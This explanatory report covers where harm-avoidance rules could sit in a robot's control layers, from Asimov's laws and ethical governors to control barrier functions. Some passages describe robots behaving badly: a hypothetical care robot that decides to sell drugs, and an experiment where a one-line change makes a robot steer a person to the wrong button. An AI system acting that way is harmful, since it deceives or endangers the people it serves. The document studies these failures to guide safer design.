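# Building harm-avoidance into the lowest layers of a robot's control system

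## The layers of a robot's control system and the proposal to build ethics into them

A robot's control system is the hardware and software that turns instructions and sensor readings into movement. Engineers usually build it in layers. Software near the top selects the robot's actions, and software near the bottom calculates how hard each motor should push in the next instant. Some engineers and philosophers have proposed putting rules against causing harm at the bottom, in the software closest to the motors, where no higher program could override them. Every movement command has to pass through that software, whichever program sent it. Whether the proposal can work depends heavily on what information reaches the bottom layer, which receives very little in most robots.

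### The control loop

Each layer runs some version of a control loop, in which the machine repeatedly measures its state, computes a command and carries it out. A thermostat does this with one temperature and one boiler, while a robot arm does it much faster and with six or seven joints.

Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes the control loop of a robot arm common in research laboratories. A thousand times a second, the arm reports the position, speed and torque (turning force) of each joint, an estimate of any external force on the arm, and a signal for contact or collision. The controlling program sends back a command, which can set the torque of each joint, or the position or speed of the joints or hand. A software library calculates the hand's position from the joint angles, its speed from the joint speeds, and the torque needed to counteract gravity.

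The loop's speed matters because the arm keeps moving between commands. A hand travelling at half a metre per second moves half a millimetre in a thousandth of a second. If the loop ran only ten times a second, the hand would move five centimetres between updates.

### From goals to motor commands

According to Vanderelst and Winfield's *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), most robot control systems fit a three-level model, though their details differ. The levels differ in abstraction and time scale. The top level is a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The controller breaks the goal into tasks (follow the corridor, open the door) and the tasks into actions (raise the arm to the doorknob, turn the wrist joint). This report further divides actions into motions, which are the paths the arm should follow, and motor commands, which are the torques that keep it on those paths.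 "Lowest layer" here means the software that produces the motor commands.

A humanoid robot from the company Figure has almost exactly this arrangement. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a slow network, System 2, that interprets the scene and the spoken request and passes goals to System 1. System 1 takes in camera images, touch and the robot's posture and produces targets for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second, and its only other inputs are the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base. System 0 is a trained neural network that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, so it has no list of rules to extend. An engineer who wanted to add a rule at this level would probably have to check the network's output instead.

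Other developers divide the work in a similar way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one Google DeepMind model that plans and talks to people and another that moves the robot. The second is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot motions.

The top layer is slow by comparison. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can steer a robot arm directly by naming the positions the gripper should move to. But Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that the model pauses for seconds at a time to work out the next movement. A fast motor loop runs 2,000 times during a two-second pause. Google DeepMind's newer Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, as UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* notes, so its commands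 have to cross a network, which adds to the delay.

*From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), divides the layers differently. It puts sensors, motors and power supply in a physical layer at the bottom, which it calls the last line of defence against physical harm. Above that are the operating system and its communication software, then a layer that combines perception, planning and control, then the cloud. The software that computes motor commands is therefore two layers above the physical layer, in the same layer as the planner. The survey also stresses that failures rarely stay in the layer where they began. A false sensor reading can pass upward and lead to a wrong movement command, which the lower layers then carry out accurately.

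### A cup, a laptop and a person

Suppose someone asks a robot arm fixed beside a kitchen counter for water. The arm fills a cup to the brim and has to carry it along the counter. An open laptop lies under the shortest route. As the arm sets off, a person reaches across the counter for the salt. The layers of the arm's control system have very different information about this scene.

| Layer | What it produces | How often | What it has to work with |
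|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | "Bring the water to the table" | Once per request | The instruction and camera images, in which it can identify a cup, a laptop and a person |
| Tasks | Grasp the cup, carry it, set it down | Every few seconds | The same objects, and whether the last step succeeded |
| Motions | A path for the hand, or a series of joint angles | Tens to hundreds of times a second | Camera images or a map of obstacles |
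| Motor commands | A torque for each joint | Up to 1,000 times a second | Joint angles, speeds and torques, and an estimate of outside forces |

In the bottom row, the cup is represented only as a weight of perhaps five newtons at the end of the arm. The laptop is not represented, and neither is the person until the arm touches them. The contact then registers as unexpected torque in some of the joints, much as contact with a cupboard door would. If the cup tips over, the measured load drops by a couple of newtons, whether the water goes into the sink or into the keyboard.

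The lowest layer can still help in this scene, because it can calculate the height, speed and tilt of the hand from the joint angles. It could therefore keep the hand level, or cap its speed, without any variable that stands for a cup. It could not keep the cup away from the laptop unaided, because another program would have to supply the laptop's position and mark it as a thing to keep dry.

Roboticists normally divide safety checks among these layers. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a scheme in which planners enforce rules about what the robot should do at all, such as forbidden goals, motion planners check that a movement is feasible, and low-level controllers prevent collisions and loss of balance. Building ethics into the lowest layer would go against this division, because ethical rules depend the most on knowing what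 things are and that layer has the least information about it.

### Protective functions in industrial robots

Factories have long had protection near the motors, though at first the main safeguard was to keep people out. ISO (2016), the international standards body, published a specification that set out four ways for robots to share a workspace with people. ISO (2025) has since moved these into its main standard for industrial robots and renamed some of them.

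With a monitored standstill, the robot halts when a person enters its space, and the safety system checks that it stays still. Under hand-guided control, the robot moves only as an operator leads it. Speed and separation monitoring keeps a minimum distance between robot and person, slowing or stopping the robot as the gap closes. That distance has to allow for the time the robot needs to react and brake. If a robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about half a metre in that time. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it below the levels that would cause injury, which vary by body part.

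Many other safety functions are simpler. OSHA, the US regulator of workplace safety, advises that no part of a robot should move faster than 250 millimetres per second while a worker stands near it to program it. Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the ISO working group behind the 2016 specification, says in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the 2011 edition of the main standard required just a few safety functions and the 2025 edition requires more than 20.

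These functions are the nearest thing in use to the proposal. They sit in the robot's controller or beside it, and an ordinary task program cannot override them to finish sooner. But they work on distance, speed and force. Marvel and Norcross (2016) explain in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* that external observer systems supply the separation monitoring function, so the "person" is whatever an outside sensor detects. Nor do the functions make a robot safe in general, since an arm that is harmless with a sponge in its gripper may not be harmless with a knife. ISO has stopped using the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be validated as collaborative.

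The kitchen arm falls outside these standards. ISO (2025), the companion standard on robot applications, excludes household products and service robots open to the public. Even for factories, it excludes hazards from inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acid. The load is also the concern with the kitchen arm's cup. A manufacturer's built-in protection can cover even less. When a programmer takes direct control of its research arm, Franka Robotics warns, "Internal supervision only prevents self-damage." Protecting bystanders then depends on the programmer and any safeguards around the arm.

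Developers of the newest robots have put the recognition of people in the high-level layers of the control system. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on an earlier Google DeepMind system, describes a high-level model that reasons about safety and triggers low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when they are needed. Parada reports that the 2026 planning model is better at detecting people nearby and stopping the robot. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the stopping behaviour of the 1.5 models as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". So the part of the robot that can tell a person from a cupboard door has no safety guarantee, and the functions that engineers do certify rely on distances and forces.

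### From Asimov's laws to working robots

The idea of building ethics into a robot's machinery comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov and his editor John W. Campbell formulated three Laws of Robotics in 1940, and *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) traces their history. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. In Asimov's stories, the robots' makers build the laws into the circuits of the "positronic brain", which is meant to make breaking them physically impossible.

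Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager, and Google DeepMind still names its robot-safety benchmarks ASIMOV. Clarke, however, read Asimov's stories as a series of tests that the laws kept failing. The robots have to decide what counts as injury, whether hurt feelings are harm, and who is human. Clarke also saw an engineering problem with building values in, because later generations will struggle to change them if their effects are scattered through a system and not written down in one replaceable part.

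Vanderelst and Winfield programmed the laws into a humanoid robot, giving ethics a separate part of its own instead of scattering it through the controller. Their "Ethical Layer" receives a proposed behaviour before the robot executes it, simulates the consequences, scores them against the rules, and then forbids the behaviour or enforces another. They argue that engineers can inspect and test such a part separately from the rest of the controller, and reuse it on other robots. In four experiments, with a second humanoid standing in for the human, the robot acted to keep the "human" from harm. The simulation treated moving agents somewhat like thrown balls, without accounting for their intentions. The layer sits beside the whole controller, not at the bottom, and checks goals and tasks as well as actions, which requires a model of the world and of human behaviour. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu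 and Selmer Bringsjord placed ethics lower, in an "ethical substrate" beneath all of a robot's other software.

Asimov's stories are not consistent about how binding a built-in law is. In "Runaround", where the laws first appeared in print, a robot has a weakly worded order to approach a source of danger and an unusually strong drive to protect itself. The Second Law outranks the Third, so the robot should obey the order. Instead, each law acts as a force in the robot's brain, and the robot circles the danger at the distance where the two forces balance.

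Engineers would say that the laws in that story are worded like constraints but behave as penalties. A penalty is an amount added to whatever the machine is trying to minimise, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. A constraint is a condition that every permitted action must meet, whatever the machine would gain by breaking it. Suppose the robot's arm can carry the cup over the laptop in 4 seconds or around it in 9. Let *T* be the time a path takes in seconds, and let *L* be 1 if the path carries the cup over the laptop and 0 if it does not. A planner with a penalty picks the path with the lowest *T* + *wL*, where *w* is the weight somebody has given to the laptop. With *w* = 3, the robot goes over the laptop, at a total of 7 against 9. With *w* = 10, it goes around, at 9 against 14. But if the person's arm then blocks part of the detour, so that going around takes 20 seconds, the robot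 goes over the laptop again, at 14 against 20. A planner with a constraint picks the fastest path among those where *L* = 0, so the robot takes the 20-second detour, or waits if the person blocks the detour entirely.

An engineer would need four things to build a constraint of this kind into the lowest layer of the kitchen arm's control system. The first is a place in the system that every motor command must pass through and that no other program can switch off or rewrite. The second is the constraint itself, in a mathematical form that the software can check within a thousandth of a second, and early enough that the arm can still brake. The third is a definition of harm, because *L* = 1 means only that the cup is above the laptop, and somebody had to decide to forbid that. The fourth is a representation of whatever the arm could harm. The lowest layer needs numbers it can use to represent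 the person and the laptop, along with some indication that the person matters more.

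## The argument for putting ethical rules beneath all other software

An engineer who wants every motor command to pass through one ethical check has to decide where in the software to put it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, argue for the operating system, the software that runs a robot's other programs and connects them to its sensors and motors. They call the check an ethical substrate. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

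1. Companies add programs to robots they already own, and the people who write those programs have neither ethical expertise nor a business reason to acquire it.
2. Two programs can each look harmless and still cause harm together, so a check on one program at a time will miss some harms.
3. Anyone who controls a robot can strip out ethical rules that sit above the operating system and still have a working robot.
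4. So every action, and every change to the robot's software, must pass through an ethical reasoning system inside the operating system.

In a short story that accompanies the third premise, a terrorist group steals a NATO robot that has excellent ethical controls above the operating system, deletes those controls, and uses the robot for its own purposes. A longer story about a care robot supports the other two premises.

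### The care robot that sells drugs

In 2084, Illium Health runs humanoid robots that look after dying patients. An internal study finds that the robots' lack of empathy is shortening patients' lives and hurting profits, so Illium buys an add-on empathy program, COLT, from a start-up. Its chief robotics officer sees no ethical or physical risk in COLT and approves it. One of the robots is caring for a man with leukaemia who has at most three months to live, and whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets. The robot comes across a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT selects this as the correct course and instructs the robot to do the same.

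A simple safety rule, such as a ban on firing a loaded gun at a person, would not stop the robot, because nothing in the plan causes obvious and immediate harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord express a version of the story in a few lines of logic to show what would stop the robot. Besides COLT, the robot has a module called GEN, which gathers facts about the world. In the table, Ob means "it is obligatory that", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and → means "if the left side is true, so is the right".

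| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Ob(take-care-of-needs) | COLT |
| needs-money | GEN |
| ¬other-legal-activity | GEN |
| take-care-of-needs ∧ needs-money → give-money | The robot's general knowledge |
| give-money → have-money | The robot's general knowledge |
| have-money → sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity | The robot's general knowledge |
| sell-drug → illegal-act | The robot's general knowledge |
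| Ob(¬illegal-act) | The robot's designers |

To start the proof, the authors also add take-care-of-needs to the general knowledge as a plain fact, which amounts to assuming that the robot does its duty. The patient needs money, so the robot gives him some, which means the robot must have money. It can get money only by selling drugs or through some legal activity, and no legal activity is open to it. So it sells drugs, which is illegal, but the designers have forbidden illegal acts, so the statements contradict each other.

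A module-by-module check combines the robot's general knowledge with one module's facts, duties and prohibitions, and looks for a contradiction. COLT passes because it contains nothing about the patient's money. GEN passes because the check leaves out the ban on illegal acts, which belongs to the robot as a whole. Adding the ban to every check would catch the problem here, but only because the general knowledge includes a copy of the duty. If the duty had been in COLT alone, both modules would still have passed, because GEN would have lacked the duty and COLT would have lacked the facts about money.

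The substrate checks all the modules together. Let *K* be the robot's general knowledge, *R* the robot's own duties and prohibitions, and *M*₁ to *Mₙ* the contents of its *n* modules. A module-by-module check tests whether *K* ∪ *Mᵢ* leads to a contradiction for each module *i* (∪ means "pooled with"). The substrate tests whether *K* ∪ *R* ∪ *M*₁ ∪ … ∪ *Mₙ* does. SNARK, a theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs), found the contradiction in the pooled statements. One pooled check covers every combination of modules, because in ordinary logic adding a statement never removes a contradiction. A robot with 20 modules has over a million combinations, too many to check one by one.

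The proposal is less definite about what should happen next. If the contradiction appears while someone is installing a module, the substrate can discard the module. Otherwise it could look for the smallest set of changes that makes the statements consistent, then carry those changes back into the modules. But the smallest set of changes may not be the right one. Deleting either the ban on illegal acts or the fact that the patient needs money would make the care robot's statements consistent in one step. Carrying a change back is also difficult when the module is a neural network, because it has no stored sentence to delete.

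### Testing the premises

The premise about expertise is easy to believe, but the substrate still depends on the people it is supposed to guard against. Each module needs a description of what it requires, permits and forbids, and of the information it has. Under the proposal, a module can work in any way, even by throwing darts at a wall, as long as this description exists. If the vendor writes the description, it will omit behavior the vendor never imagined, such as COLT recommending drug dealing. Alternatively, software could construct the description automatically, and the paper cites formal results showing that logic can represent any program. However, a logical description of a neural network's arithmetic would probably not contain a statement as useful as "the patient needs money".

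Even an honest expert can get the descriptions wrong. Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, raises this problem in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur et al., 2023), which she co-wrote with Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and others. Her example is a smart home that follows the doctrine of double effect, a principle that permits harm only as an unintended side effect of doing good. In a fire at night the house should turn on the lights, but that uses electricity. If an engineer has listed using electricity as both a harm and an intended result of switching on the lights, valid reasoning from that mistaken description will lead the house to leave its occupants in the dark.

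The strongest premise is that modules can break a rule in combination even when each works correctly. Suppose the kitchen arm's fetching module must carry the water by the shortest route, its mapping module has detected the laptop under that route, and its designers have forbidden carrying water above electronics. Neither module contains a mistake, and only a check that considers the fetching duty, the map and the ban together will find the conflict.

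A consistency check, however, finds only conflicts with rules that somebody wrote down. If the care robot's designers had not forbidden illegal acts, the drug plan would have passed. The designers also cannot include every respectable ethical theory to be safe. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede in the 2023 paper that, as far as they can tell, any two of the main theories are inconsistent with each other, and that they have no developed solution. A substrate that combined two such theories would contain a contradiction before anyone installed a module. The procedure therefore starts with somebody choosing one theory or a compatible set of theories.

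The premise that people will strip out a robot's ethical rules rests on a comparison with cars. Many cars have speed limiters, and drivers can find instructions online for disabling them while leaving the car just as easy to drive. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect people to have far stronger reasons for removing the ethics from a military robot. The car example does not really support their remedy of putting the rules lower down. An electronic speed limiter is usually part of the engine's control software, about as close to the engine as software gets, and people remove it by reprogramming that software. A thief with enough time could likewise replace a stolen robot's whole operating system. Hardware that runs only software with the manufacturer's cryptographic signature would make this much harder, and it would protect rules at any level.

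Putting ethical rules in the operating system helps protect them from casual removal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord worry about hospital IT staff as well as hackers, and an IT department can delete an add-on much more easily than it can rebuild an operating system. But in the 2023 paper they also claim that only an ethical operating system can guarantee that the rules will stay in force against cybercriminals. Placing the rules there is not enough to guarantee this.

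### How low the substrate is

The requirement puts the substrate between the sensors and motors on one side and all the reasoning software on the other. Although that sounds like the lowest layer, the proof about the care robot uses the concepts of a patient, a need, money and the law, which can't be expressed in the joint angles, speeds and torques available to the software that computes motor commands.

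The substrate is low in the sense that other programs depend on it and cannot go around it, but not in the sense of working with simple, fast signals. The core of an ordinary operating system is low in both senses, because it can allow or block a program's access to a file without interpreting what the file means. An ethical substrate has to interpret what an action means, so it needs the robot's whole knowledge base, including all the results from the camera software and the planner.

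Approving a plan does not ensure that the robot follows it. A prover can approve "carry the water around the laptop", but the motors receive a stream of torque commands, and a faulty or hostile program could get approval for one plan and send the commands for another. To prevent this, the substrate would have to produce the motor commands itself, or another check near the motors would have to confirm that the movement matches the approved plan.

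The term "operating system" is also used more loosely in robotics than in ordinary computing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare their imagined operating system to ROS, a widely used set of robot software. ROS normally runs on top of a conventional operating system such as Linux and often sends movement commands to a manufacturer's separate motor controller. A substrate inside ROS would have at least one layer of software below it.

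Their own working system did not meet their requirement, as they openly admit. It added ethical reasoning to DIARC, an existing robot platform, in four levels. The first was a fast, shallow check that passed a situation on if it seemed to need ethical thought. The second looked for a similar past case. If that gave no confident answer, the third reasoned more slowly in a logic of belief and obligation, and the fourth added reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. DIARC consulted these levels only when the system classed a situation as ethically charged, so most plans, actions and software changes could bypass them, which the requirement forbids. Carrying a cup of water, for example, might never trigger the first level. They explained that their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots.

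### Other places for the rules

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already put an ethical check in much the same position for armed military robots. The survey *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that researchers generally credit his group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe this "ethical governor" as a bolt-on component between the robot's control software and its actuators. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits.

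When the control software proposes firing a weapon, the governor turns sensor and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It checks these against prohibitions from the laws of war and orders that require force. The robot may fire only if it has identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition applies, and at least one order requires force. The governor then searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to work while doing little damage to the surroundings. If it finds none, or if an earlier test fails, it blocks the shot. Whenever it intervenes, it also notifies the planner and the human operator.

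This design is cautious by default, because the robot fires only if someone has ordered it to. A kitchen arm could not get the water to the table if each of its thousands of small movements needed a specific order.

The governor also depends heavily on perception. Arkin and colleagues assume that a robot can tell legitimate targets from civilians, though they acknowledge that the technology of the time couldn't do this in most situations. They tested the governor in simulation, and *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* points out that the test scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance. So the tests show that the governor can apply its rules to correct facts, but not that a robot can get those facts right, which is the hardest part. More recently, *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robot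 arms.

Arkin also suggested putting ethical limits deeper in the controller. His final report to the US Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), distinguishes between suppressing unethical behaviour after the robot has generated it and designing behaviours with ethical limits from the start. He called the second approach ethical behavioural control. It applies to reactive behaviours, rules that turn a stimulus directly into a response, such as stopping when an obstacle appears. Each behaviour must be unable to produce an unethical lethal response to any stimulus. Lecture slides by Briggs (2010), *Governing Lethal Behavior*, compare this to not shovelling too much coal into the engine in the first place. They also quote Arkin's caution that these were "initial thoughts" and that a general version would need more research.

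Of all these proposals, ethical behavioural control comes closest to building harm-avoidance into the lowest layers. But it has the same weakness that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord found in module-by-module checks, because a robot usually combines several behaviours. Suppose the kitchen arm adds together two responses, one moving the hand 20 centimetres to the left, away from the person, and the other moving it 30 centimetres forward, towards the table. If the laptop lies ahead and to the left, the combined movement would carry the cup over it, even though neither movement would do so alone. Arkin's design kept the governor at the end of the chain, where it would check the combined response.

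*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) had raised a broader objection to safety through reactive behaviours. Engineers would have to design the robot's interactions with its surroundings separately for each of a general-purpose robot's many goals, and again for each user if users had different ideas of harm. A reaction that keeps the hand away from the laptop is useful when the arm is carrying water, but it would also stop the arm from closing the lid when the owner asks. One owner may want the arm to stay well clear of an old paper notebook that another would throw away.

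The objection is strong for limits that depend on what things are for. It is much weaker for a cap on speed or contact force, which can serve almost every goal, though a frail person might need a lower cap than a factory worker. Arkin's later work shows both sides. In an interview with Yueh-Hsuan Weng, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (Weng, 2017), he explained how his group adapted the governor to watch over people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The basic architecture carried over, but the laws of war did not cover a patient and a caregiver shouting at each other, so the group replaced them with rules based on occupational therapy guides.

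Vanderelst and Winfield put their ethical layer beside the whole controller partly for this reason. They see it as an advantage that engineers can install different versions of the layer on one robot and activate the one that suits the user or situation. That answers Weld and Etzioni, but it makes the rules easier to replace, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted to prevent.

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon put most of the ethics in the top level of a robot's controller. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) model the controller on a ship's crew. An execution level carries out orders such as "left rudder 30 degrees", a tactical level runs tasks such as searching an area, and a strategic level takes the place of the captain. A mission is a chart of goals, and each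 goal ends when the robot succeeds, fails, or is about to break an ethical constraint. In the last case, the robot switches to a different goal, such as consulting a human commander. Before the mission, software can check the chart for any path that breaks a constraint. Officers can also read the chart, which helps to keep a person responsible for the result. The software check assumes that the robot can recognise when it is about to break a constraint.

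The kitchen arm shows how these designs would differ in practice.

| Design | How it would keep the cup away from the laptop | What other software must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical substrate (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord) | Reject any plan that conflicts with the ban on water above electronics | Statements about the cup, laptop and route, and a description of every module |
| Ethical governor (Arkin and colleagues) | Block the movement just before the motors and ask for a new plan | Statements that the hand holds water and that a laptop is below it |
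| Ethical behavioural control (Arkin) | Build the limit into each reaction that moves the hand | The laptop's position and the contents of the hand, as inputs to each reaction |
| Ethical layer (Vanderelst and Winfield) | Simulate the possible routes and choose one with an acceptable outcome | A model of the cup, the laptop and the person |
| Three-level controller (Brutzman and colleagues) | Leave the goal "carry the water" for another, such as asking the person to move the laptop | A warning that the cup is about to pass over the laptop |

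All five need some other program to recognise the laptop. Moving the rules up or down changes who can bypass them and how late they can intervene, but it does not remove this need.

### Turning an ethical robot to bad ends

A check with enough information to prevent harm also has information that could help someone cause it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated this with two small humanoid robots, one of which played a human. The "human" had to choose between two buttons on the floor without knowing which brought a reward. The assistant robot had that information and predicted which button the "human" was approaching. It then simulated five actions it could take: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing at either button.

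The assistant scored each predicted outcome by its value to the "human", *q*ₕ, and its value to the robot itself, *q*ₑ. With *q*ₕ as the overall score, the assistant waved its arms and pointed out the correct button whenever the "human" set off towards the wrong one. When Vanderelst and Winfield changed the score to *q*ₑ, the assistant went to the correct button itself. When they changed it to −*q*ₕ, it directed the "human" to the wrong button. The three programs differed in a single line, and the code for predicting what would help or hurt the "human" stayed the same.

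Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising". Because they had full access to their own code, the experiment shows how little an attacker would have to change but doesn't test how hard it would be to get in. They doubt, however, that engineers can keep a determined attacker out. They recommend against settings that users can adjust, although they had earlier praised the ethical layer for its adaptability. They also warn that hackers could still reach rules fixed in the code. Encryption would help, but only as long as nobody stole the keys.

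Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* also considers making the robot confirm its rules with a secure server. In the 2016 version, a robot that failed this check would stop working, while in the 2018 version it would keep running without its ethical rules. Only a robot that stops would satisfy Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, because one that keeps running gives an attacker a way to switch the ethics off. In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield advocated ethical robots but called for laws and governance to prevent misuse. In 2018, they seriously doubted the wisdom of putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

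The finding means that the ethical substrate must resist tampering as well as attempts to bypass it. An attacker who reversed its judgements would influence every program above it. A substrate that can only approve or reject plans could not start a harmful action itself, but if its judgements were reversed, a planner that kept submitting plans until one passed would end up with a harmful one.

A simpler rule contains less information that an attacker could use. An attacker who raised the kitchen arm's speed limit from 250 to 2,500 millimetres per second would make the arm much more dangerous, but the speed-limit code contains no information about where the laptop is or what the person cares about.

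## What it means for a controller to obey a constraint

A speed limit is easy to enforce, because software can check each command and reduce any that exceeds the limit. Keeping a robot arm from carrying a cup over a laptop is harder, because a moving arm needs time to stop. If the software waits to check until the cup is above the laptop, it is too late. Control engineers therefore define a set of safe states and limit how fast the machine may approach the edge of that set.

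### Safe sets and forward invariance

A state is a list of numbers that describes the machine and its surroundings at one moment, such as the arm's joint angles and the position of the laptop. The safe set contains every state that the constraint allows. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the standard survey of the subject, describes the safe set with a single function, *h*, which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the kitchen arm, let *h* be the horizontal distance in metres from the cup to a no-go zone that covers the laptop and the space above it. Another program has to recognise the laptop and supply the zone.

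A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. This is what control engineers mean by "safe", and it is a stronger claim than a good test record. Kim (2026) points out in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that a robot can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next one. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, a proof of forward invariance covers every path that the equations of motion can produce.

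In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo worked out what forward invariance requires: whenever the state is on the edge of the set, *h* must not be falling. That rule alone would let the cup rush towards the laptop at full speed as long as it stopped dead at the edge, which no real arm can do. Some later methods required that *h* never fall anywhere, so the cup could never move any closer to the laptop than it started. Ames and colleagues present a condition between these two:

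d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly far from the edge, where *h* is large, but only slowly near the edge and not at all at the edge itself. If the machine always has at least one command that meets this condition, *h* is a control barrier function, and a controller that uses only such commands keeps the machine in the safe set.

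### How a safety filter changes a command

Suppose the planner commands the hand to move straight towards the no-go zone at 1.0 metre per second, and *α* is 2 per second. Since *h* falls at the speed of approach, the condition limits this speed to *αh*. When the cup is 0.3 metres from the zone, the limit is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres per second, so the software reduces the commanded speed to that. At 0.05 metres, the limit is 0.1 metres per second.

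A smaller *α* makes the arm more cautious, as these speed limits show:

| Distance from the zone | *α* = 1 per second | *α* = 2 per second | *α* = 5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0.05 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.25 m/s |

With *α* = 5, the filter would not change the request until the cup was 0.2 metres away. With *α* = 1, it would start slowing the hand at 1 metre. A lower *α* is more cautious but slower. A hand moving at the limit takes about 1.2 seconds to get from 0.5 to 0.05 metres away with *α* = 2, and twice as long with *α* = 1.

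The software that makes these cuts is a safety filter. In each cycle of the control loop it solves a small optimisation problem. If *u*ᵣ is the requested command and *u* is the command that goes to the motors, the filter must

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ᵣ‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The filter picks the permitted command closest to the requested one. If the planner asks for 1.0 metre per second towards the zone and 0.4 metres per second along its edge, the filter cuts the first to the permitted 0.6 and leaves the second unchanged. Ames and colleagues note that when there is only one condition to meet, a formula gives the answer directly. This helps when the software has a thousandth of a second to find it.

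The loop has to be fast for the guarantee to hold. If the filter ran once every two seconds, a hand moving at 0.6 metres per second would travel 1.2 metres before the next check and pass over the laptop. This is a good reason to put the filter near the motors rather than in the planner.

Even with the filter, the planner has to find a way around the laptop. If the planner keeps sending the cup straight at the laptop, the filter will hold the cup near the edge of the zone indefinitely, because the closest permitted command is to stay almost still.

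### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only under five conditions, any of which can fail in the kitchen. The equations of motion must be right, the sensors must measure the state accurately, the motors must be able to carry out the commands, at least one permitted command must exist at every moment, and someone must have supplied the correct safe set.

The equations in the example describe the cup as a point that moves at exactly the commanded speed, but a full cup of water doesn't move that way. The hand may stop two centimetres short of the zone while the water carries on over the rim and lands on the keyboard. The filter can keep *h* positive throughout and still allow this spill, because *h* has no term for the water.

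Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter for this situation, a robot arm carrying water near a laptop. They too assumed direct control of each joint's speed, which is probably reasonable for a slow arm. But it means the filter sits one step above the torque commands and depends on lower-level software to turn speeds into motor commands. When engineers cannot analyse that software, for example because it is a trained neural network, *Layered Safety* (2026) recommends starting with a small *α* and adjusting it until the robot performs well enough.

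Sensing errors shift the edge of the safe set. If the camera software places the near edge of the laptop four centimetres too far from the cup, the filter will let the cup move up to four centimetres over the real laptop. If the cup is that far over when the software corrects the position, *h* is −0.04, and the barrier condition requires the hand to back away at 0.08 metres per second or more. Ames and colleagues count this recovery as a practical advantage, because noise and modelling errors will sometimes push a real machine out of its safe set. Recovery takes a few seconds, though, and it doesn't help if the cup tips in that time. An engineer can add a margin around the laptop to allow for sensing errors, but has to know roughly how large they are.

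The arm must also be able to brake hard enough to obey the constraint. With *α* = 2, a hand moving towards the zone at 1.0 metre per second has to start braking at 2 metres per second squared when it is half a metre away. If the arm can brake at only 0.8 metres per second squared, because its motors are weak or because harder braking would spill the water, it needs 0.625 metres to stop, and the cup ends up 12.5 centimetres inside the zone.

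One solution is to reduce *α* to 0.8, so that braking starts 1.25 metres away. Another is to include the braking distance in *h*. If *d* is the distance to the zone, *v* the speed of approach and *a* the strongest braking available, the engineer can use

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

At half a metre and 1.0 metre per second, *h* is now −0.125. The state is already outside the safe set because, although the cup is still well away from the laptop, nothing can prevent it from getting there. Ames and colleagues generalise this method by simulating an emergency manoeuvre from the current state and setting *h* to the closest the machine would come to breaking the rule.

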